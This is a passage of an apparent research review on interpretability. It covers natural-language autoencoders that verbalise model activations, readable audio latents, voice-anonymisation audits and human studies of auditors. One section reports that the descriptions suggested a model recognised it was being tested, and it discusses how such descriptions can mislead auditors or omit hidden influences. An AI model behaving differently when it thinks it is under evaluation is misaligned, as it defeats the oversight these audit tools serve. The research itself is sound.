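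The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true statement from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a good test of individual statements. False statements on a related subject also mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, because naming the wrong Korean source, for example, still helps the reconstructor find roughly the right region.

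*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audits a description by reversing one statement at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. A large drop in quality shows that the reconstruction depends on the wording, but the paper reports that reversing a false statement can also cause such a drop.

Designers can reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs in the usual way for 500 rounds, then for 50 more with an extra reward from a language model that checked the descriptions against the text. This made the checkable statements substantially more accurate. When they penalised false statements throughout training, the descriptions had fewer errors but became vague.

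These checks cover only statements about the text, which the auditor already has. Statements about what the model is doing with the text are more valuable and much harder to check. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations. The rate tended to fall when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a vector encoding only how artificial a prompt looked would show the same pattern.

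### Why reconstruction can't certify the words

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth from a description. An example with two words shows why. Suppose a model's vector is (1, 0) when it is about to rhyme with "rabbit" and (0, 1) when it is about to rhyme with "mouse". One NLA uses the two words normally, while the other swaps them:

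| Model's vector | Normal NLA writes | It reconstructs | Swapped NLA writes | It reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | rabbit | (1, 0) | mouse | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | mouse | (0, 1) | rabbit | (0, 1) |

Both have an FVE of 1, but anyone who reads the second one's descriptions will be wrong every time.

The general proof takes one line. Let *σ* be any rewriting of descriptions that keeps different descriptions different. The new verbaliser writes *σ*(*V*(*h*)), and the new reconstructor reverses the rewriting before it does anything else:

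*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

Any score that depends only on the round trip is therefore the same for both pairs, but a reader learns different things from them, depending on whether the reader and the NLA use the words in the same way. Yang similarly argues that training never forces one number in a learned latent to mean "pitch". Writing the latent in English doesn't fix what its parts mean either, and the problem is harder to notice because the words look familiar.

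The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap their words. The warm start pushes them strongly toward ordinary English, and among NLAs that people actually train, those with better scores might also be easier to understand. But Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner gave one NLA a warm start on implausible explanations. It scored an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, yet a language model judged only 0.7% of its statements plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

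An edit like the one to the couplet would expose the swap. When the model is about to rhyme with "rabbit", the swapped NLA writes "mouse". If an auditor changes this to "rabbit", the reconstructor produces a push from (1, 0) toward (0, 1), and the model becomes more likely to rhyme with "mouse", which would not match the edited description. This test works because the auditor knows what effect the word "rabbit" should have. The auditor would find it much harder to say what should change in the output if a description of a hidden motive is true.

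### Picking the true account from close rivals

To find out what readers do learn from NLA descriptions, Denamganaï tested Qwen2.5-7B on 96 real conversations and Gemma-3-12B on 93. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, the user's actions and the assistant's actions. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two details, such as replacing a "reality-shifting adventure" with a "time-traveling adventure". A different language model, the judge, read the NLA's description of a single vector from near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the true account.

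The score is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account, with 0.5 for guessing. A judge might do better than that without any evidence, for example because the rivals sound edited. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with a description from a different conversation, to get a floor, and calculated

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

In a separate, easier test, the judge had to separate the true account from true accounts of other conversations. These are the results for Qwen:

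| Judge reads | Wording of the true account | Score for finding the right conversation | Score against close rivals | Floor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLA description | original | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| NLA description | paraphrased | 0.827 | 0.591 | 0.533 | 12.5% |
| Transcript | original | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | paraphrased | 0.957 | 0.965 | 0.575 | 91.8% |

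The descriptions were good enough to identify the conversation but contained little that could rule out a false claim close to the truth. Gemma's descriptions were better, but their gains of about 25% were still far below the gain from the transcript.

The near-perfect results for the transcript are partly due to the design, since Denamganaï kept only rivals that another model had already rejected after reading the same transcript. However, a much smaller model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another, still gained 63% from the transcript. The poor results for the descriptions may be due partly to the verbaliser and partly to Qwen's vectors, where many of the details may be absent or difficult to extract. A linear probe on those vectors gained only 17% with the original wording and 5% with the paraphrases.

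An auditor with the transcript could answer questions like these without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested a question the transcript can't settle, whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the same question without the hint showed whether it had. A typical hint was a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Linear probes partly detected the hint's influence in the vectors, scoring 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen on two sets of questions and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no judge or other program gained more than 8% from reading them.

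These descriptions all came from one position, just before the answer, so descriptions from other positions might have mentioned the hint. Even so, an auditor can't conclude that the vector lacks some information just because an NLA's description omits it.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B and found that neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA raised the score after the first 100 rounds. They suggest that the vectors may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probes suggest otherwise, at least for the two models in that study.

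### Private codes and quotations

The verbaliser and reconstructor may share a private code, so that the details that seem to be missing are in the text but only the reconstructor can decode them. To test this, Denamganaï used a reconstructor as the judge. It converted the description and each candidate account into vectors and picked the account whose vector was closest to the description's. If a private code carried the details, the verbaliser's own reconstructor should have done better than one from the other model's NLA.

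Qwen's own reconstructor and the outsider differed in their gains by only 0.3 points. Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 points more than the outsider with the original wording but 18 points less with paraphrases. The Gemma pair may therefore share some conventions, but even its own reconstructor gained less than 30% against close rivals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French damaged the reconstruction only slightly. Adding a little invisible noise to CycleGAN's maps, by contrast, changed the rebuilt photograph.

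Quotation seems to be a larger problem than secret codes. Bazzani and Mossing built a variant whose verbaliser receives the vectors for 12 consecutive tokens instead of one. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They then trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the complete variant.

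Quoting works because the reconstructor is a copy of the audited model's early and middle layers, so given the same words, it can repeat much of the calculation that produced the vector. A quotation can therefore be accurate, readable and very useful to the reconstructor while telling the auditor nothing new. The auditor already has the words and wants to know what the model computed from them, but the description leaves that out because the reconstructor recomputes it from the quotation.

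Bazzani and Mossing do not consider this a major problem yet, because the variant did about as well as the standard version on most of their tests and better at dating books. But they found another sign that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. After the first 100 rounds of training, their NLAs became worse at revealing a book's period and the method a model had used to solve a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Denamganaï also cites work by Anurin, who concludes that publicly released NLAs mostly summarise the preceding text.

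### Compared with words that have fixed meanings

The round-trip test that Rossi and Rodolà require of LAC's parser has the same weakness. If the sender and receiver both swapped "warm" and "bright", every label would still arrive intact and the output would be unchanged. An auditor with the original recording could discover this swap by recomputing the labels, but there is no formula for "about to rhyme with rabbit", let alone for "suspects a test".

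LAC's fixed list also makes omissions easier to interpret, because what an NLA's description covers depends on what training has favored and may vary from one vector to the next.

However, LAC can't explain an already trained model, and its list leaves out anything its designers did not think of. An NLA could be useful in both cases. An NLA for a sound generator would need some changes, because the verbaliser normally starts as a copy of the audited model, and most sound generators can't write English. But its descriptions would be easier to check, because many of their statements would be about measurable properties. If the text described a note as low and bright, an auditor could check both words with a pitch tracker and a formula for the centroid. Designers could also use those measurements as the accuracy reward, in place of a language model's judgment.

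## Is it enough to measure the input and the output?

Users could ignore the latent and measure only the input and output sounds. This is a serious problem for Rossi and Rodolà's claim, because if those measurements show which aspects of a sound a model preserved or altered, users may not need a readable representation at all.

### One voice, before and after

Suppose a voice conversion program, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, turns a man's recording into a woman's voice. The auditor knows nothing about how the program works. The measurements might look like this (the numbers are made up):

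| Property | Original | Rebuilt in the same voice | Converted voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words recognised | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Length | 3.1 s | 3.1 s | 3.1 s |
| Median pitch | 118 Hz | 118 Hz | 205 Hz |
| Pitch range | 7.0 semitones | 6.9 semitones | 6.8 semitones |
| Third formant | 2,450 Hz | 2,440 Hz | 2,810 Hz |
| Jitter | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Similarity to the original speaker | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.21 |

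The third formant is a resonance of the mouth and throat. Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) links it to how hoarse a voice sounds. The similarity score in the last row comes from a trained speaker recogniser.

The pitch rose by 12 × log₂(205/118), or about 9.6 semitones, but its range hardly changed. The words and the timing survived.

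The "rebuilt" column is a control in which the program converts the man's voice into itself. Jitter fell by 0.5 points in the converted voice and by 0.4 points in the control, so most of the drop comes from rebuilding the audio, not from the change of voice. *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026) uses the same kind of control. It multiplies the pitch of recordings by factors from 0.5 to 2, including a factor of exactly 1 to measure the damage from resynthesis alone.

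For the question of what changed, this table is more useful than a LAC sentence, which describes only the source.

### Auditing voice systems from the outside

Engineers already test opaque voice systems in this way. The VoicePrivacy Challenge is a recurring competition for programs that disguise a speaker's voice. In the 2024 edition, the programs also had to preserve the words and the speaker's emotion. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, report the results for 36 systems on three measures:

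- The equal error rate (EER) shows how well a system hides identity. A speaker recogniser decides whether two recordings come from the same person, and the EER is its error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often. A rate of 0% means perfect identification and 50% means guessing.
- The word error rate comes from a speech recogniser that learned from ordinary speech.
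- The emotion score is the average share of neutral, sad, angry and happy recordings that a classifier gets right. Guessing would give 25%.

The organisers assume that an attacker has a copy of the disguising program and can retrain the speaker recogniser on its output. These are the results for four of the systems:

| What carries the speech | EER | Words wrong | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|
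| Unprocessed recording | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| Transcript only | 49.5% | 3.75% | 31% |
| Transcript plus pitch and emotion features | 46.3% | 4.78% | 29% |
| Learned vectors | 34.5% | 2.37% | 61% |
| Transcript or learned vectors, chosen at random for each recording | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |

The transcript hid the speaker almost perfectly and kept most of the words, but the classifier recognised almost none of the sad recordings as sad. The learned vectors preserved much more emotion and more of the speaker's identity. Finding these differences did not require interpreting the latents.

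All three measures, including the word error rate, depend on what another trained model can recognise. None is a named descriptor with a fixed formula. The 2022 challenge included one, the correlation between the pitch curves before and after processing. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) dropped it because systems no longer had to preserve intonation, and Tomashenko and colleagues add that the organisers found it not informative or reliable enough. The emotion score that replaced it is closer to what users care about, but a low score doesn't show whether the pitch became flatter, the timing changed or the voice lost its roughness.

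Researchers test neural codecs in much the same way, as Lee and colleagues did with their classifiers for speaker traits. *AffectCodec* (2026), which presents a codec for expressive speech, notes that large evaluations consistently find emotions harder to recognise after a codec has rebuilt the recording. The size of the loss depends on the bitrate, the design and the training data. A different paper, also called *AffectCodec* (2026), measures the loss on three benchmarks and reports that its codec's largest gains over earlier codecs come at 3 kilobits a second or less.

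### What a list of descriptors can miss

An outside audit covers only the properties someone chooses to measure. In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems from the 2024 challenge on 40 speakers. They ranked all 40 speakers by similarity to each disguised recording and measured how often the right one came first, which would happen 2.5% of the time by chance.

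Comparing the disguised recordings by pitch, or by patterns in the speech sounds, no longer identified most speakers. A recogniser trained on disguised speech did better, ranking the right speaker first 12.8% of the time for one of the organisers' own systems and 69.4% for a system based on a neural codec. For the codec system, a correct first place reveals log₂(40 × 0.694), or 4.8, of the 5.3 bits needed to pick one speaker from 40. Someone who measured only pitch would have concluded that both systems hid the speaker well.

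In the organisers' system, part of the explanation is a property that is easy to name. The system replaces the voice and alters pitch and energy, but keeps the original length of every phone (a single speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun"). Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi (2025), in *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems*, tried to identify its disguised speakers from these lengths alone. They compared two ways of using them with a recogniser that hears the whole sound. The figures are EERs, so lower means better identification:

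| Recordings combined on each side of a comparison | Average length of each phone | Every length, in order | Whole sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.8% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 25.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

With eight recordings, the lengths in order identified people almost as well as the whole sound did. The averages were much less useful, although they come from the same measurements. Adding "average phone length" to a list of descriptors would therefore have caught only a small part of the leak. The successful version needed a trained network to find patterns in the sequence, and nobody has given those patterns names. (The attack also used exact transcripts to find where each phone began and ended, which a real attacker might not have.)

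*Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) reports that traces of a speaker's accent also survive anonymisation and help to identify the person.

If an auditor doesn't measure phone lengths, they can reach the output unnoticed. But if the labels in a true bottleneck inside the model leave them out, the decoder never receives them and can at most guess them from the other labels.

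### Learned measures can also mislead

A trained recogniser can also miss things. The codec-based system and the system that chose at random between transcripts and learned vectors both had an EER of about 41%, so they looked equally safe. But when Chandra and colleagues counted how often the correct speaker ranked first, the figures were 69% for the codec-based system and 5% for the other. They suspect that the codec team had not properly disguised the recordings that the attacker compares with the target. If they are right, the recogniser failed because the two sets of recordings did not match, not because the disguise was good.

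A good privacy score may also just mean that the attacker was weak. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to attack seven existing systems. The best attackers cut the EER of these same systems by 7 to 18 percentage points.

*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, therefore adopts a stronger attacker. Three systems carried over from the 2024 challenge scored 27%, 30% and 34% then, and now score 17%, 14% and 21%. Some of this drop may be because the test now also includes pairs of speakers of different genders, who may be easier to tell apart.

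Measuring pitch again next year with the same program will give the same number, but a finding that "identity is hidden" can be overturned when someone trains a better recogniser.

### When descriptors explain a difference

A similarity score can show that two voices differ without showing how. *Improving Low-Resource Dialect Classification Using Retrieval-based Voice Conversion* (2025) gives an example of descriptors providing that information. In a plot of learned vectors, recordings from the same speaker formed clusters, which merged after voice conversion. The program had therefore removed much of what distinguished the speakers, but the plot doesn't show what it removed.

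The descriptors were more specific, showing that pitch curves hardly changed while the variability of the third formant fell from 92.26 to 40.99. The program had made the resonances of different voices more alike but left intonation mostly unchanged, which helps to explain why dialect remained in the recordings. A before-and-after table for one sentence would not have shown this, because a drop in variability only appears across many recordings.

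Descriptors can also help explain another model's mistakes. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) examines why detectors of fake speech struggle with recordings that software has restored or given a different voice quality, such as a creaky voice. One of its measures, H1–H2, compares the strength of the first two harmonics and reflects how long the vocal cords stay open in each vibration. Restoration shifted real and fake speech by about the same amount, but conversion to a voice that turns creaky at the end widened the gap between them by 0.61 decibels on H1–H2 and 0.99 on a related measure. Engineers can use these results to decide which acoustic differences to look at, though the results do not prove that the detectors rely on them.

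For some questions, named measurements are about as accurate as the best learned vectors. In *Voice Timbre Attribute Detection with Compact and Interpretable Training-Free Acoustic Parameters*, Chiu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict experts' judgments of which of two recorded speakers sounded brighter, hoarser, thinner and so on. Its input was 26 numbers, the averages and variability of 13 acoustic measures. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the best learned vectors and 70.4% for vectors from ECAPA-TDNN, the type of speaker recogniser that the 2024 challenge used to measure identity.

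So the recogniser that identifies speakers well is a poor guide to how a voice sounds. But neither recognisers nor acoustic measures fully replace a listener. Chiu and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which acoustic measures agreed moderately with people on whether two voices were the same, but much less on how similar they were. Speaker recognisers matched human judgment only at a broad level, and both kinds of measure missed finer details that people heard.

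### A limit for recordings that nobody tested

Measuring inputs and outputs only ever covers a sample. Suppose an auditor runs 300 recordings through a program and finds no trace of the speaker's accent in any output. If 1% of recordings leaked the accent, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for similar recordings and for leaks that the test can detect. The ceiling on a LAC sentence, by contrast, holds for every sound, including untested ones.

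A transcript gives a similar guarantee for speech, as long as nothing else passes through. In *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2026) studied a program that transcribes speech and has a synthesiser read the text aloud. Such a program had seemed almost perfect against the standard attacker from the 2024 challenge, with an EER of 48.2%. When they used a larger recogniser, the EER fell to 34.8%.

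Because the synthesiser receives only text, Franzreb and colleagues could conclude that the clues must be in the words. From the input and output alone, the result would look like a faulty synthesiser letting some of the original voice through. The test recordings were audiobooks, and most of the readers had read different books. The easiest reader to identify was reading *The Theory of the Leisure Class*, from 1899. An attacker given only the sequence of phones, with no sound, had an EER of 32.3%, slightly better than the attacker who heard the speech. On recordings of ordinary conversations, that second attacker's EER rose to 45.9%.

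The readable bottleneck changed the diagnosis here. Without it, engineers might have spent months improving a synthesiser that was not at fault. But the guarantee depends on the transcript containing only what the speaker said. A strong accent could cause typical transcription errors, which would pass through as text.

### Where a change came from

Named parts inside a system also make it easier to find the source of a leak. Miao and colleagues describe two versions of a multilingual program that transcribes speech and reads it out in a new voice. The first also passes on the speaker's pitch, energy and phone lengths, with the pitch and energy altered. The second estimates all three from the transcript. Averaged over four languages, the EER was 11.8% for the first version and 40.5% for the second.

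The three properties together must therefore have carried much of the speaker's identity. Phone lengths are the most likely source, because the program already alters the other two, but confirming this would require removing one property at a time. The improvement was smaller in English, from 8.5% to 22.7%. Distinctive vocabulary could be one reason, as in the audiobooks that Franzreb and colleagues studied.

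This comparison was simple because the program has a separate input for each property. In a codec whose vectors mix pitch, timing and voice, an engineer would first have to find the relevant directions with a probe or a sparse autoencoder, which would add uncertainty.

Auditors of an opaque system have one way to investigate causes, which is to change the input. For example, they can raise the pitch of a recording, change as little else as possible, and see how the output changes. This can show that the output depends on the pitch of the source, but it can't show which part of the system is responsible, so it is less useful to an engineer trying to fix a problem.

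### Predicting the effect of an edit

Past outputs are little help in predicting what will happen when someone changes a setting for the first time. A readable control gives them at least some idea of what to expect. *Private kNN-VC* (2025) adds two such controls to a voice converter that works with learned vectors. One moves the phone lengths away from the speaker's own, and the other limits how many different ways the output can pronounce each phone. A slight change to the lengths raised the EER from 10% to 15%, and replacing them completely raised it to 22.5%. Even the mildest pronunciation limit tested gave 22.5%.

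Both controls hid identity, as their names suggested. But the researchers had to measure the output to learn how much they hid it, and that both also made emotions harder to recognise.

Sometimes the name suggests the wrong result. In the 2024 challenge, one team added pitch and emotion features to a transcript-based system so that it would preserve more emotion. As the earlier table shows, its emotion score was slightly lower than that of the system with only a transcript. (The two teams trained their synthesisers on different recordings, which may have affected the comparison.)

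An opaque system can also have a predictable control. The system that switched at random between transcripts and learned vectors had a setting for how often it used each. As it used transcripts more often, it hid identity steadily better and preserved steadily less emotion, while word errors stayed between 3.2% and 3.3%. Users could predict the effect of this setting from a few measurements, even though they couldn't read the learned vectors.

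### When the original is missing

Comparing input and output requires both recordings. The recipient of disguised speech usually doesn't have the original, and providing it would defeat the purpose of the disguise. A LAC receiver can at least check its output against the sentence.

An auditor who has both recordings learns little more from the sentence about what changed. The sentence is still useful, mostly for ruling out what could not have passed through it and for tracing errors, but both uses require that information from the input reach the output only through the sentence. This is a narrower advantage than Rossi and Rodolà claim.

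## Do readable representations make people better auditors?

A readable code helps an auditor only if people can use it to reach correct conclusions, and testing that requires an experiment with people. No such experiment seems to exist for LAC or any other readable code for sound. The closest controlled test used pictures and curves, and found large differences between representations. In studies where people had to catch a model's mistakes, readable information sometimes helped them and sometimes hindered them.

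### Rebuilding a target with unnamed sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a slider for each number in a generative model's latent. The screen showed the model's current output, a target, and their percentage agreement. Participants moved the sliders until agreement reached 90%, or 75% for handwritten digits. They could skip a target after 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who understands what each slider does should need less trial and error.

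The first collection, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in type, size, rotation and position. The second, Sinelines, contains curves that follow

*x*ₜ = *z*₁*t* + *z*₂ + *z*₃ sin(*z*₄*t* + *z*₅)

so five numbers set the slope and height of a line and the size, frequency and phase of a wave. The third was MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits.

For shapes and curves, Ross and colleagues compared a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained only to reproduce their input, with a model that had sliders for exactly the five properties that generated the data. MNIST has no known list of properties, so they compared the VAE and autoencoder with three "disentangled" models, whose training aims to make each number in the representation control one property. One of the three, a semi-supervised model, also used labels to learn a separate control for the digit.

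Fifteen people contributed to each row of this table, which covers the models with five-number latents:

| Data | Model | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True properties | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True properties | 83% | 4.0 |
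| MNIST | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN (disentangled) | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE (disentangled) | 62% | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 |

The experiments on shapes and curves had 90 online participants, 60 of whom did a different task, and the experiment on digits (MNIST) had 105. The gap between the autoencoder and the true properties is statistically clear despite the small groups. The MNIST figures probably understate the differences, because Ross and colleagues left out anyone who matched none of the seven targets. In a version with ten numbers, they kept 42% of the autoencoder's participants and 88% of the semi-supervised model's. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower the autoencoder's average from 35% to about 15% and the semi-supervised model's from 71% to about 62%.

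Another ten people thought aloud while working with MNIST and could write their own labels beside the sliders. Four of the five who used the smaller semi-supervised model labeled its digit control "number", "digit" or "class". No slider of the matching autoencoder got a label from more than one person.

The MNIST models all use learned latents, but some of these latents are much easier to understand through manipulation than others. The result of comparing LAC with "a learned latent" would therefore depend heavily on which latent the experimenter chose.

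### Why a simpler quiz failed, and what the sliders leave out

The other 60 people took a quiz. They saw one output and guessed whether a latent number was low, medium or high, with sample outputs to help them. When the samples were sorted into those three groups, people did better on the true properties of dSprites than on its autoencoder (75% against 61%). On Sinelines, they did better on the autoencoder (81% against 65%). None of the quiz differences met the strict significance threshold that Ross and colleagues set because they ran many statistical tests.

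Participants could answer by matching pictures, without working out what the number did. The autoencoder's samples sometimes varied so little within a group that matching was trivial. Some questions about the true properties were hard for reasons unrelated to understanding. For example, a shape turned by almost 360 degrees looks like one that has hardly turned, and changing the frequency of a very small wave barely alters the curve.

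The slider task avoids these problems, but it isn't an audit, because participants had a live score. An auditor who wants to know which properties a model has altered has no such score. Participants who didn't understand a model often moved one slider after another until the score stopped rising. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time.

The model also generated every target from one of its own latents, so some setting of the sliders could always reproduce the target exactly. The test therefore left out any details that the model drops from real pictures. The sliders had no names, even those that controlled the true properties, so the study shows the value of a well-organised latent, not of readable words.

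### When visible workings make mistakes harder to catch

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a formula that used either two or eight features. Some saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so any differences between the groups came from the presentation.

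People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed good predictions no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-feature version. The important case for an audit was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula priced much too high because it ignored the odd combination. The last column compares people who saw a formula with people who did not. The effect sizes are calculated from the reported test statistics.

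| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correction of the mistake by those who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller by 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Smaller by 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate first | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People did not have to guess the model's prediction | Smaller by 0.37 |
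| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartment | No clear difference |

These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what you would expect if transparency helped people spot errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. People who could predict the formula's answer may also have already settled on a high price. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess the formula's answer first.

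A LAC sentence describes a sound, not a formula, so the result may not apply here. But someone who reads 47 labels before listening could miss an obvious change in the sound. The third experiment suggests an easy precaution, which is to listen to both sounds and write down any differences before reading the descriptions.

### Named concepts and a model's wrong answers

The best evidence on named concepts comes from concept bottleneck classifiers. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them. One group had no help, another saw the model's answer, and the third saw the answer and six named concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", which they could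 edit to see how the answer changed.

| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Someone who always accepted the model's answer would have scored 80%. The concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study compared with the answer alone.

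Seeing the concepts did help people judge the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This is the most direct evidence that readable intermediate information can help people catch errors, but it is not very strong, because the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047) and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

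In the email task, participants who could edit the concepts changed 22% of the wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. For the sparrows, whose features are easier to see, the figures were 33% and 5%. Even with the sparrows, people left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged, though they may have noticed some of them. About a third of the participants never edited anything. The sparrow participants who did edit reached 86% accuracy, significantly better than the 79% for participants who saw only the answer, but they may also have been more careful.

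Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found a similar pattern with 104 blackjack players. Seeing concepts such as the value of the player's hand raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with a good model and from 78% to 81% with a worse one. Players agreed with the model more often on moves where they edited a concept (87% versus 77%), but editing did not significantly improve accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that people sometimes trusted the model too much.

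They also found that edits often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. The model and its users seemed to weight the concepts differently. An auditor who checks every concept's name may therefore still be unable to predict how the rest of the model will use the concepts.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a "human intervention" experiment in which a program, rather than a person, added a concept from the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, which shows that the classifier's predictions depend on the caption. But a person looking for errors would not know the correct class in advance.

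### Did names raise confidence more than accuracy?

The concept studies don't show a general rise in confidence. Bogani and colleagues found no difference in confidence between groups for the emails. For the sparrows, median confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was 4 with editable concepts and 3 without help. Confidence with editable concepts was not significantly higher than with the answer alone. Participants who edited concepts were a little less likely to think the system could outperform a novice.

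In the first apartment experiment, people's confidence in the visible two-feature formula was a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than their confidence in the hidden eight-feature one. They did not follow the visible formula more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. Furby and colleagues asked players how well they understood the model's explanations. The groups that saw concepts gave average scores of 0.74 to 0.78 out of 1, while players who had seen no explanations gave average scores of 0.71 and 0.74.

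*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls an explanation misleading if someone finds it helpful but misjudges whether the model's prediction was right. In 582 responses from 32 people, a concept bottleneck model that detects product faults had the lowest rate of misleading explanations among three systems, at 3.1%. All three systems explained their predictions, so the study can't show how well people would have judged the predictions without an explanation.

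### SAE features as an auditor's tool

Few studies have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with people as auditors. In the study by Diwan and colleagues, listeners checked labels by matching recordings to them, but did not search for faults in a model.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) came closer. Its tool ranks the 6,144 entries of an SAE by how often a news classifier is wrong when each entry is active, and shows example passages for each entry instead of a written label. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs each explored the classifier for half an hour and then gave interviews.

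The students liked the rankings and found entries linked to many errors. But the tool showed only short snippets, so they couldn't always tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article was mislabelled. Some also had trouble reproducing an entry's behaviour with their own text, partly because words outside the snippet can affect it. The study had no comparison group and did not count the errors they found, so it provides little evidence about their accuracy.

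Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector of AI-written text from SAE entries whose written labels predicted their activity well. They intend it for people such as teachers and reviewers, but in their main tests they gave the labels of the active entries to Google's model Gemini and asked it to edit AI-written texts to remove those features. After three rounds, the detector classified 60% to 100% of the texts as human. A plain request to make the text sound more human achieved this for at most 8.7%.

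The labels therefore do identify features that affect the detector. They also helped the researchers explain why the detectors had been suspiciously close to perfect at recognising AI-written peer reviews. One influential entry responded to double colons after bold headings, and it was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and only 11 by people. An auditor would want to know about this kind of shortcut, although Dugan and colleagues point out that a consistent formatting habit may be a legitimate clue. In an informal check, about half of the labels they examined were too broad to some degree.

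### How many labels can a person use?

A LAC sentence has far more labels than the six concepts in the study by Bogani and colleagues. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of longer concept lists. They showed 125 people photographs with a list of concepts and asked which concepts were present in each photograph. Participants then used either the concepts or example images to guess which of four answers an image classifier had given.

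| Explanation | Median time for each photograph | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct guesses of the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 72% | 65% |
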